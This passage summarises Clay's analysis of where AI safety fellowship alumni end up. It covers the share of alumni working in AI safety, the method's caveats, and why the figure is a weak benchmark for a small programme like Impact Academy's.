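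An outside analysis, Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, gives a rough idea of what people do after such fellowships. It covered the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS and 67 from Pivotal, but none from Impact Academy's. About 80 per cent seemed to be working in AI safety, and about 11 per cent had gone on to another fellowship. Clay called the first figure "directional" because he had no formal definition of AI safety work and judged many cases by eye. He also found only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who had left the field may have been less likely to do so.

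Clay did not measure how many of these people would have entered the field anyway, but was looking for collaborators to help him try. The 80 per cent figure would also be a weak benchmark for Impact Academy's programme, which may have been small. If it had ten fellows and the same underlying success rate as the others, anywhere from six to all ten could end up in the field by chance.
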